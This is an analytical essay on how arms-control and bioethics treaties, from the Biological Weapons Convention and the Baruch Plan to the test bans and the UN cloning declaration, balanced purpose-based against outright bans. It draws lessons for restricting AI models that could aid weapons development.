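The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it by running an enormous biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which the government set up in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

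The wording of Article I was adequate for this case. Making anthrax weapons has no peaceful justification, and a visitor who saw the production lines and munitions could have recognised their purpose. But the convention gave nobody a right to visit. A suspicious government could only consult the other parties or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The BWC Fourth Review Conference recorded in 1996 that no party had ever lodged such a complaint. The conference's *Summary Records of Plenary Meetings* (1996) report that the UN Secretary-General, in a message to the conference, referred to a party with a "full-scale biological weapons programme" but did not name it.

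The convention still has no inspectors. The United States has argued that biological activities are inherently impossible to verify and that inspections would endanger the commercial secrets of biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses almost the same criterion, but its members must declare their stockpiles and let OPCW inspectors watch them being destroyed. Eight states declared stockpiles, and Libya, Russia and the United States missed the final extended deadline of April 2012 for destroying theirs. By December 2021 members had destroyed over 98 percent of what they had declared, according to the OPCW (2021). The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023, with inspectors continuously present at its two remaining plants.

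This comparison favours inspections, but they may not explain all of the difference. Most of the states that declared stockpiles had already decided to give them up, and the Cold War had ended. Inspectors are also much better at confirming the destruction of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, and the OPCW later found that chemical weapons had been, or had probably been, used there. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights under the convention until it resolved 19 issues with its original declaration. The suspension did not make Syria comply, but the OPCW could at least list specific problems, which nobody could have done for Biopreparat during the Cold War.

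### A general purpose criterion for AI

The Biological Weapons Convention already bans a pathogen that someone designs with AI for use as a weapon, and a government that deliberately supplied a model to help with such work would probably breach the ban on assistance. But a model is neither a biological agent nor, in most cases, equipment designed to use one. A treaty that applied the criterion to the models themselves might contain this illustrative clause:

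> 1. No party shall in any circumstances train, adapt, acquire, keep or transfer an AI model that can give substantial help in making biological or chemical weapons, except for a permitted purpose.
> 2. The permitted purposes are medicine, research, education, industry and protection against such weapons, including tests of what a model can do.
> 3. The model's training data, its safeguards and the range of people with access to it must be consistent with the stated purpose.

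The third paragraph replaces "types and quantities" because the quantity of AI is weak evidence of intent. A hospital needs far less toxin than an army preparing an attack, so the quantity of a toxin helps show its purpose. But the largest AI training runs probably produce general products for ordinary customers, while someone adapting an existing model to help with weapons might need only a tiny fraction of that compute. The number of copies is also weak evidence, since a popular product may need thousands and an attacker needs only one.

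The clause works best on a specialised model. Suppose a military laboratory takes an open-weight model, trains it further on records from old weapons programmes and removes its refusals of dangerous requests. If the laboratory says its purpose is defence, other parties can ask to see the vaccines, detectors or safety tests that the model has contributed to. The dispute would resemble the one over biodefence, and inspectors would have similar evidence.

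A general assistant is much harder to judge. Its developer wants to sell lawful help with medicine, teaching and office work. If the parties judge the model as a whole, nearly every model will pass, including one that could help a novice make a weapon. They could instead require a justification for each dangerous capability. For example, they might ask why a public assistant needs to give detailed advice on making a virus more contagious when its developer could reserve that help for vetted biologists. This is probably the most useful form of the criterion for AI, but it depends on being able to separate the dangerous capability from the valuable ones.

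For other harms the separation may be impossible. If the parties extended the clause to cyberattacks, it would have to cover models that find flaws in software. Defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, using much the same data and skills, so a rule about training data would not distinguish between them. The purpose can also change without any new development. The holder of an unrestricted model only has to type a different request, whereas a government that converts a stock of toxin into weapons has to build or buy something to deliver it, which may leave evidence.

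A ban based on the developer's purpose does not protect against a model that its developer cannot control. A developer with only permitted purposes might keep honest records, cooperate with every inspector and still build a system that causes a disaster. A treaty meant to prevent that would have to restrict the training itself, whatever the developer intended.

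## Treaties that prohibit an activity whatever its purpose

A treaty can forbid an activity outright, even for people with good reasons for it. States give up more under such a rule than under a general purpose criterion, because they lose the activity's benefits along with its dangers. But the rule is easier to enforce, since an accuser only has to show that the activity took place. Negotiators have tried this mainly with nuclear technology and missile defence, where the innocent and hostile versions of an activity often look the same.

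### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal. They began with the most popular proposal of the time, under which states would outlaw atomic weapons but keep their own atomic industries, and international inspectors would look for cheating. After seven weeks of study, the consultants unanimously rejected this proposal in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

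Their main reason was that building a power station and building a bomb require much of the same work. A government that mines uranium, enriches it and runs reactors has already done most of what a bomb requires, so inspectors would have to watch every stage. One estimate called for 300 inspectors at a single enrichment plant, and they would have to check on people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

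The consultants proposed transferring the dangerous activities from individual countries to an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could carry out the less dangerous activities under licence. A government that opened its own uranium mine would then be acting illegally, even if the ore was for a power station. As Barnard and colleagues put it, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". Other countries would be warned as soon as the mine opened, instead of having to trace the ore for years to see where it went.

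The plan depended on the fact that nobody could make atomic explosives or power without uranium. The consultants acknowledged that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron would do. They also wanted some of the dangerous work to continue. They thought a ban on studying atomic weapons would be hard to enforce and "would itself be dangerous", because nobody would know what a violator might build. In their view, the Authority had to know at least as much as anyone trying to evade it.

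Drawing the line between dangerous and safe activities was difficult. The safe ones included using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors. With some supervision, they also included power reactors that ran on "denatured" material, which supposedly could not explode without a difficult purification. The consultants estimated that a country would need two or three years to turn the material from one such reactor into a few bombs. People publicly questioned denaturing almost at once. The Department of State's April 1946 press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, describes a meeting of Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety it offered. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that denaturing of this kind is not technically possible. The consultants expected to get some of the line wrong and wanted the Authority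 to keep re-examining it.

### The Baruch Plan and its failure

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress would accept him. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous activities, but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He worried that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. The consultants had instead proposed spreading the plants among countries so that a seizure would not leave one country far ahead.

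The order of the plan's steps caused as much trouble as the veto. The United States would stop making bombs only after the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would have given up little and could still back out. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that his own government was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

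Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. This was close to the treaty that the American consultants had rejected, and it would have required the United States to disarm first. On 30 December the commission voted ten to none to adopt its report endorsing Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, a newspaper report reprinted in *1946*). The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the vote did not resolve the dispute.

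Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks carefully without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to give it up. The two governments also distrusted each other over Poland, Germany and Iran. Even with better diplomacy, the Soviet government would probably have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a mortal threat.

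Nobody tried the consultants' system, so the failure doesn't show that they were wrong about enforcement, but it does show how much a government must give up before a rule of this kind can work. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that compares the episode with present disputes over AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and in 1957 states set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects national programmes but does not own them. By then the world had lost its chance to prevent an arms race. The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

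### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, permits much of what the consultants had warned against. Countries without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium and run reactors for peaceful purposes, while IAEA inspectors check that they do not divert material to weapons. But Article II prohibits these countries from making or acquiring nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices" for any purpose.

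The extra words were necessary because engineers then had serious plans to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals and harbours, releasing natural gas from rock and creating underground storage. The United States carried out 27 such tests under Project Plowshare. One, the Sedan explosion of 1962, left a crater in Nevada almost 400 metres wide. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, some to put out fires at gas wells.

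A nuclear explosive that can dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon. Its designers have to solve the same problems as weapon designers, and each test shows them whether their solution works. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty had exempted peaceful devices, a party could have lawfully developed and tested a bomb. Inspectors could have confirmed that the explosion made a crater, but not that the government had no other purpose.

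States without nuclear weapons did not want to lose the supposed benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, so Article V promised them access at a low price that excluded research and development costs. The countries that already had nuclear weapons would supply the devices under international observation. As in the 1946 plan, only certain parties could carry out the dangerous activity, and everyone else could share the results. But those parties were now five national governments that kept their weapons, instead of an international body. India considered this discriminatory and refused to join.

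On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on the condition that India use it for peaceful purposes. India argued that a peaceful explosion did not break this condition. Canada disagreed and suspended nuclear cooperation. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb, and India openly tested weapons in 1998.

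India was not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1974, so it did not violate it, but the case still shows how the two kinds of rule differ. Canada had to argue about what "peaceful" meant, whereas India's intentions would not have mattered had it been bound by Article II. Suppliers learned from this. Rosenthal and Stern (2019), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, explain that countries receiving American nuclear material must now agree not to use it in any nuclear explosive device or for any other military purpose.

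The broader record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is fairly good. In 1960 John F. Kennedy feared that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capability by 1964. Nine had nuclear weapons in 2023, and only three acquired them after 1970, according to the same compilation. In the volume edited by Harris, Robert Rosner finds it remarkable that there have been so few major violations. The ban on explosive devices is only one reason for this record. American alliances gave countries such as Japan less reason to want a bomb, and inspections, export controls and sanctions made one harder to get.

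### The partial test ban

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how to detect underground ones. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away. A small underground explosion mainly produces a tremor, which the instruments of the time often could not distinguish from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

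The disagreement became one about how many inspections to allow each year. The United States had at one point wanted about twenty. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. He believed that American representatives had hinted they would accept so few, and he regarded a larger number as an excuse for spying. The Americans lowered their demand to seven but would not go below that.

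Made-up numbers illustrate the difference between three and seven inspections. Suppose that instruments record 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. The chance of visiting at least one of the ten tests is about 53 percent with seven inspections and about 27 percent with three. But a government that conducted only one secret test would have a 93 percent chance of escaping inspection even with seven. Inspectors would do better if they could pick the most suspicious tremors, and much worse if the host could delay them or keep them away from the right spot. The number of inspections therefore meant little until the parties had agreed on how sites would be chosen and what access inspectors would have.

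In the summer of 1963, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union gave up trying to ban underground nuclear tests and quickly agreed to ban the rest. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also prohibits underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible. The treaty has no inspectors because the parties could detect the banned explosions from outside one another's territory. It covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests, so using a nuclear explosion to dig a canal is also prohibited if the debris would cross a border.

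This greatly reduced fallout, although France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. It did much less to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, where they conducted more than a thousand. Dissatisfied U.S. senators kept pressing for a complete ban. In 1973 a Senate subcommittee considered a resolution urging the president to suspend underground tests for as long as the Soviet Union did, and to propose a treaty banning all tests.

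The superpowers instead agreed in 1974 to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. This agreement did not cover peaceful explosions, so they needed a second treaty in 1976 to prevent either side from testing a bigger weapon and claiming the test was an excavation. The second treaty applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions and let each side send observers to the largest group explosions.

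### The comprehensive test ban and its present status

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 commits its parties not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", whatever its purpose or location. Late in the negotiations, China dropped its demand for an exception for peaceful explosions in exchange for a provision that allows a future review conference to consider the matter. All the parties present would have to agree before work could begin on an amendment, and the amendment would have to rule out any military benefit. Ruling out such a benefit is close to impossible, for the same reasons that the peaceful label had been unreliable.

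The complete ban was easier to accept by then because peaceful explosions had turned out to be of little use and few governments still wanted them. Plowshare had produced natural gas that was too radioactive to sell, and the United States ended the project in the 1970s. Governments also kept many other ways of maintaining weapons, such as computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

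Even this simple rule is partly unclear, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States takes the ban to cover any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and has accused Russia of breaking that standard. Very small explosions are hard to detect from a distance. But the ambiguity matters less than it might, because a country needs much larger tests to develop its first advanced weapons, and others can detect those.

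India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Nearly 180 states have ratified the treaty, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its annex, which have nuclear technology, ratify it. Nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999.

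Most governments have behaved roughly as if the ban applied. North Korea was the only country that openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025, and the treaty's monitoring stations, already in operation, detected all six of its tests. This restraint may not last. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered American nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Because the treaty is not in force, nobody can use it to demand an inspection. Governments have not yet agreed on a text for a separate proposal to ban making fissile material for weapons.

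### What "develop" meant in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that if one side could shoot down the other's missiles, the other would build more. According to a Department of State (1972) analysis, each side could keep two defensive sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In Article V, the parties also promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles.

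The treaty did not define "development". If the word covered a physicist's calculations or a laser experiment in a laboratory, neither side could check that the other was complying. The parties had agreed to verify the treaty with "national technical means", chiefly satellites, which cannot see inside a laboratory. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1972 that prohibited development started when a prototype or rough working model moved from the laboratory to field testing. He said an important reason for drawing the line there was that earlier stages were hard to verify.

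So an engineer could build a laser on a bench and fire it at a target across the room, but mounting the same laser on an aircraft and firing it at a missile would break the treaty. The engineer's purpose would be the same in both cases, but other people could see the second test.

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences that might include lasers or other weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed such systems to be developed and tested. On the administration's new "broad" reading, Article V covered only the kinds of components that existed in 1972, namely interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The treaty would restrict defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, only when a country wanted to deploy them.

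Supporters of the broad reading relied on a statement that the parties had attached to the treaty. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the parties promised to discuss "specific limitations" on systems of a new kind if anyone created them. The supporters argued that this promise would be pointless if Article V already covered such systems. They also asked how anyone could create a system without first developing it. A paper titled *ABM Treaty Interpretation* concluded that the restrictive reading was inconsistent with the treaty documents as a whole. It also called the development and testing of space defences vital to national survival, which suggests that its conclusion did not rest on the treaty's wording alone.

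The promise to discuss new technologies would still have had a purpose under the restrictive reading. Article V bans the development of mobile systems but allows the development of fixed, land-based ones, so a party could lawfully have developed a fixed laser defence and then wanted to deploy it. The treaty also defines a missile defence by what it does, and adds only that such systems "currently" consist of missiles, launchers and radars. The Department of State's 1972 analysis listed the ban on developing space-based systems without any exception for new technology. Supporters of the broad reading could fairly point out that the analysis mentions only deployment in its passage on future systems, but on balance the restrictive reading fits the treaty's text better.

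Reagan accepted the broad reading as legally correct but decided not to act on it for the time being, according to the column *Gerard Smith's Efforts to Rewrite the ABM Treaty*, which sides with the administration. Many senators objected that they had approved the treaty on the basis of testimony like Smith's, and Congress withheld money for tests that the restrictive reading prohibited. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 to build the defences it wanted.

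The restrictive reading had still allowed a great deal of research. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which favoured the broad reading, acknowledged that the administration had pursued a vigorous programme of designs and laboratory tests while obeying the restrictive one. The programme also planned field tests of fixed, land-based components that used new technology. Officials could test some parts of a mobile system too, if they could show that the parts were too minor to count as components. A ban that begins at field testing lets a government come quite close to a forbidden weapon and gives it a strong incentive to argue about what the ban covers.

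### Why treaties rarely prohibit research

Smith's line suggests that a ban on development should start at the first step other countries can observe. If a treaty bans research that nobody can see, only honest governments will give it up. They may also be unable to prove their innocence when a rival accuses them. The American consultants had another reason to protect research in 1946, since inspectors who do not understand a technology will miss new ways of misusing it.

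The best objection to this approach is that the first visible step may come too late. Negotiators who look for something they can verify may ban conspicuous activities but leave dangerous ones legal, much as the Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most fallout while the superpowers went on improving their warheads. Starting the ban at a late stage of development was tolerable for missile defence, because a laser in a laboratory cannot stop a missile and a country would need years to build a working system. It would work poorly for an engineered virus that could escape from the laboratory, or for an AI system that its developers might lose control of before they released it.

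This objection is strong, but it supports an earlier ban only if someone can enforce it. What others can observe depends partly on what governments will permit. Smith's line reflected the limits of satellites, and the chemical weapons inspectors who later entered factories could see far more. Stricter inspection, however, raises the same problem as in 1946, when neither side would accept the exposure that effective control required. It may be better to look for an earlier step that is still visible, as the consultants did when they chose uranium mining. Proposals to cap the size of AI training runs follow this logic, since the largest runs need many chips and much electricity.

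There is also a case for keeping purpose in the rule, as the protocol on blinding lasers does, because technical limits can go out of date. If a treaty limits the power of a laser or the size of a computation, an inventor may find a way to do the same harm while staying below the limit. The test bans partly avoid this problem because they simply prohibit nuclear explosions, however the device is built.

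Governments gave up peaceful nuclear explosions after learning that they were worth little, but they have never given up enriching uranium for power stations, which is much more useful and can also lead to a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that AI already has great economic value, and that controlling its supply chain would probably disrupt more industry than nuclear controls did. Banning AI whatever its purpose would therefore do far more economic harm than banning nuclear explosions did, unless negotiators could confine the ban to a small part of the technology.

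## The failed United Nations treaty on human cloning

From 2001 to 2005, members of the United Nations discussed a treaty against cloning human beings. Almost every government wanted to outlaw the birth of cloned babies, and none had to give up weapons or worry about a rival's. But they could not agree whether to also forbid cloning embryos for medical research, so formal treaty negotiations never began and they produced only a non-binding declaration.

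### One procedure with two uses

The usual method of cloning is nuclear transfer. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2006) quotes an explanation by the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies. A scientist removes the nucleus, which contains the genetic material, from an egg cell and replaces it with the nucleus of a cell from an adult's body. If the egg then starts to divide, it may grow into a blastocyst, a ball of about 100 cells. Researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996.

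Up to this point the work is the same whatever its purpose. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the blastocyst in a woman's uterus, where it might develop into a baby with the same nuclear genes as the adult. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists take cells from inside the blastocyst and grow them in a laboratory. This destroys the embryo but yields stem cells, which can turn into any of the roughly 200 specialised cell types in the human body. Researchers hoped to use them to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, diabetes and spinal injuries.

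A treaty could therefore prohibit either implanting a cloned embryo or creating one. The narrow ban, on implantation, would resemble an end-use prohibition on a weapon, and laboratories could still create cloned embryos for research. The broad ban would forbid creating them for any purpose.

### From a shared aim to rival drafts

In August 2001 several researchers told the US National Academy of Sciences that they planned to clone humans, RFE/RL reported. The Italian embryologist Severino Antinori claimed to have lined up 700 couples, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Puts Off U.N. Ban on Cloning*. France and Germany responded by asking the UN General Assembly to start work on a treaty.

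The proposal by France and Germany covered only reproductive cloning. The German delegate, Christian Much, argued that this was the only way to get quick results and "win the race against some irresponsible researchers", according to a United Nations press release. In November the Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, approved the plan without a vote. The two countries hoped to conclude a treaty before the end of 2003.

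Despite the easy start, the sponsors of the 2001 resolution did not all agree on its approach. Arsanjani counts ten that later opposed it, including Spain, Italy, Portugal and Uganda. The list of sponsors in the UN's catalogue, United Nations (2001), also includes Costa Rica, which soon led the campaign for a broad ban.

By October 2002 the committee had two rival drafts, both reproduced in the United Nations' *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2002). Germany introduced the narrow one on behalf of 22 states. Under this draft, the Assembly would take up other forms of cloning "as a priority" once negotiators had finished the first treaty. Spain introduced the broad one, which eventually had 37 sponsors, including the United States. It still allowed scientists to clone DNA, tissues, organs and animals, so the dispute was about embryos alone. The committee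 postponed the matter for a year. In a later account, Much said that France and Germany had a clear majority in 2002 but did not push for a vote because they wanted consensus.

In 2003 the supporters of a narrow ban moved part of the way towards their opponents. Belgium's draft (L.8) called for a treaty that would ban reproductive cloning everywhere and require each state to ban other human cloning, place a moratorium on it or regulate it under national law. The narrow draft of 2002 had left these other forms to a later agreement. Arsanjani considers the change a substantial compromise for Britain, which had at first wanted to leave research entirely to national law. Costa Rica's new broad draft (L.2), which had 57 sponsors by late October, still called for a treaty against all human cloning.

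### A delay by one vote

The committee never voted on either draft. On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to put off the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the record in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Britain, France, Germany, China and Japan voted for the delay. The United States, Costa Rica, Spain and Italy voted against it.

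Iran said that the OIC was not taking sides, but the delay helped the supporters of a narrow ban. The New Atlantis, a magazine that favoured a broad ban, wrote that Costa Rica's draft had been on the verge of passing. According to a United Nations press release on the meeting, Belgium's delegate called the motion unsatisfactory but supported it to gain time. Uganda, an OIC member that had sponsored the broad draft, voted against the delay.

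In December the General Assembly cut the delay short by putting the subject back on its agenda for 2004 (United Nations, *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda*). Britain was "profoundly disappointed" that other states had tried to overturn the committee's vote.

If one state had switched from yes to no, the motion would have failed and the committee could have voted on the drafts. But a victory for L.2 would only have opened negotiations on a treaty that several important countries were unwilling to join. In October 2004 Britain said it would neither take part in negotiating a broad ban nor sign one, according to the United Nations (2004). China dropped its objection to including rules on research cloning in a treaty against reproductive cloning, but still wanted each state to decide whether to allow the research. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said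 he personally favoured therapeutic cloning but that the decision belonged to the member states, according to UN News' *General Assembly legal committee resumes debate on anti-cloning text* (2004).

Costa Rica's ambassador claimed 62 co-sponsors that month, according to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican says no to cloning at UN assembly*. But Arsanjani notes that Angola, Chile and Malawi withdrew their sponsorship, and Pincock's *UN considers cloning* reported that observers thought a vote was too close to call. Neither side wanted a vote it might lose, and on 19 November the committee avoided one by agreeing to work on Italy's proposed declaration instead of a treaty.

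### The declaration of 2005

The two sides also fought over the wording of the declaration, although it could not bind anyone. In February 2005 Belgium proposed a sentence calling on states to prohibit the reproductive cloning of human beings, and other forms of human cloning where they were incompatible with human dignity. The committee rejected it by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005). So governments that all opposed reproductive cloning voted down an explicit call to ban it. Supporters of a broad ban could not accept Belgium's sentence because it treated reproductive cloning as a separate and clearer wrong. The committee did agree to mention an earlier UNESCO declaration against reproductive cloning in the preamble.

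On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 states were absent, and fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted in favour. Some delegations later told the UN how they had meant to vote. Those votes would have made the result 91 to 35, with 39 abstentions, but the recorded vote did not change.

The declaration calls on states to outlaw human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would make this a call to ban all human cloning, or "to the extent that", which would let each government decide which forms to ban. Arsanjani points out that the French and Spanish versions use *dans la mesure où* and *en la medida en que*, which fit the second meaning better.

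Governments took advantage of the ambiguity. When the committee approved the text, the United States said the declaration called for laws against all human cloning. Russia also voted in favour, but said it allowed states to develop therapeutic cloning under suitable laws. Britain, Belgium and China voted against it and stressed that it was not binding. Norway and Canada also voted no, although they opposed all human cloning at home. Norway saw no value in a non-binding text adopted by a divided vote, while Canada thought the wording strayed into reproductive rights.

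### Whether a narrow ban would authorise research cloning

The supporters of a broad ban had two main arguments. One was that a narrow ban would give approval to the research it left out. Its premises, drawn from several delegations, are roughly these:

1. A cloned embryo is a human life that the law must protect.
2. Research cloning creates this life in order to destroy it.
3. A treaty that bans only reproductive cloning implies that research cloning is acceptable.
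4. It is worse for the United Nations to approve such killing than to have no treaty on cloning.

Tanzania's delegate argued that a narrow ban would implicitly authorise the creation and destruction of embryos, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2003). The US government made the same claim in a fact sheet (2004). Carolyn Willson, legal adviser to the US mission, went further, arguing that a law that allowed scientists to create cloned embryos but forbade anyone to let them become babies would in effect require their destruction.

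The third premise is weak as a claim about law. A treaty that forbids one act does not authorise every related act. For example, the protocol on blinding lasers does not authorise lasers that burn people. The narrow draft of 2002 would also have required the treaty to specify that its ban "does not imply the endorsement of any other form of cloning". States could have kept stricter laws, and the draft urged them to ban or suspend other forms of cloning that were contrary to human dignity. Willson was right about the fate of the embryos, but scientists who cloned embryos for research would destroy them even without a treaty, and Britain intended to continue the research in any case.

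The third premise is more convincing as a claim about politics. Fear of cloned babies had brought governments to the talks, and a narrow treaty would have removed that fear. According to The New Atlantis, it had always been clear that a second treaty, on research, would not get enough support. France and Germany could promise to discuss one but could not make Britain or China agree to it. A supporter of the broad ban could therefore reasonably refuse to start with the part that had wide support, a ban on cloning babies.

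The deeper disagreement was about the first premise. Singapore's delegate observed that some people think human life begins at conception and others 40 days later. Britain's delegate added that it was inconsistent to allow in vitro fertilisation, which also destroys embryos, while rejecting research cloning. This is a good objection to governments that allow in vitro fertilisation and condemn research cloning, but those who reject both could reply, as Portugal's delegate did, that tolerance of different moral views does not extend to violations of the right to life. Leaving research to national law is not neutral for anyone who accepts the first premise, because it means letting each country decide whether to permit killing.

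### Whether anyone could control cloned embryos

The other main argument for a broad ban was practical and did not depend on the moral status of embryos. It held that a ban had to stop cloned embryos from being created, because later controls would fail. Research cloning would improve the technique that reproductive cloning also needs, and it would produce many cloned embryos. The Philippines' delegate expected millions. He said that despite any regulation, at least one would reach a woman's womb, through crime, for money or in an attempt to "rescue" it. By then it would be too late, because no decent government would force the woman to have an abortion. A US official also told the Los Angeles Times that nobody could distinguish a cloned embryo from a natural one.

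Britain answered that it already controlled the research. Its regulators reviewed each project, licensed it only for limited purposes and allowed no work on embryos more than 14 days old. These controls would not stop a determined criminal, but neither would a broad ban, since Antinori and others had announced their plans without waiting for research cloning to become common. A doctor would also need a willing woman, a clinic and nine months, so there would be many witnesses. A genetic test after the birth could show that the child had the same nuclear genes as an adult, so the threat of prison could deter doctors even if nobody could stop a pregnancy.

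Belgium and Sweden gave the better reply when they pointed out that the countries able to clone embryos were among those that would stay outside a broad treaty. Their laboratories would keep producing embryos, with no common ban on implanting them. The control argument therefore supports a broad ban only if the countries with the laboratories join it.

Tanzania and Portugal feared that laboratories would need vast numbers of eggs and would exploit women in poor countries to get them. Britain replied that its stem cell bank could multiply cells and share them, so researchers would not need a new embryo for every patient. Opponents of research cloning preferred stem cells from adults, but Britain's delegate said that adult cells are less versatile. The delegate also cited a joint statement by 63 science academies that supported a ban on reproductive cloning only.

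### The case for banning only reproductive cloning

Supporters of the narrow ban started from the one point everybody agreed on. Much, speaking for France and Germany, told the committee in 2003 that failing to compromise would send scientists the message "Do as you please". Both governments were stricter at home. Germany had banned all forms of cloning in 1990, and France was preparing to do the same. They said they did not want to make their national laws a universal standard if that would prevent worldwide agreement. The New Atlantis called this a transparent ploy. But the position is coherent, since a government can think research cloning is wrong and still believe that a treaty against it would fail.

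Italy objected that a ban on something every state already opposed would "restate the obvious". But only 54 countries had specific laws on the subject in 2003, according to a UNESCO figure quoted by Honduras, and a treaty would have obliged every other party to pass one. The United States had a stronger objection, that a few countries with commercial interests in biotechnology should not paralyse the many that wanted a broad ban. Those many countries could have made a treaty among themselves, which would have had moral weight but would not have covered much of the research it was meant to stop.

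### A bargaining model

A simple model can show why years of discussion did not produce a treaty. Suppose a treaty needs the consent of two blocs, which rank the three possible outcomes as follows.

| Rank | Narrow bloc | Broad bloc |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow ban | Broad ban |
| Second | No treaty | No treaty |
| Last | Broad ban | Narrow ban |

Each bloc rejects the other's proposal because the broad bloc prefers no treaty to a narrow ban, and the narrow bloc prefers no treaty to a broad one. Having no treaty is neither bloc's first choice, but any treaty would leave one of them worse off. Better diplomacy or more trust would not help as long as the blocs' preferences and the options stay the same.

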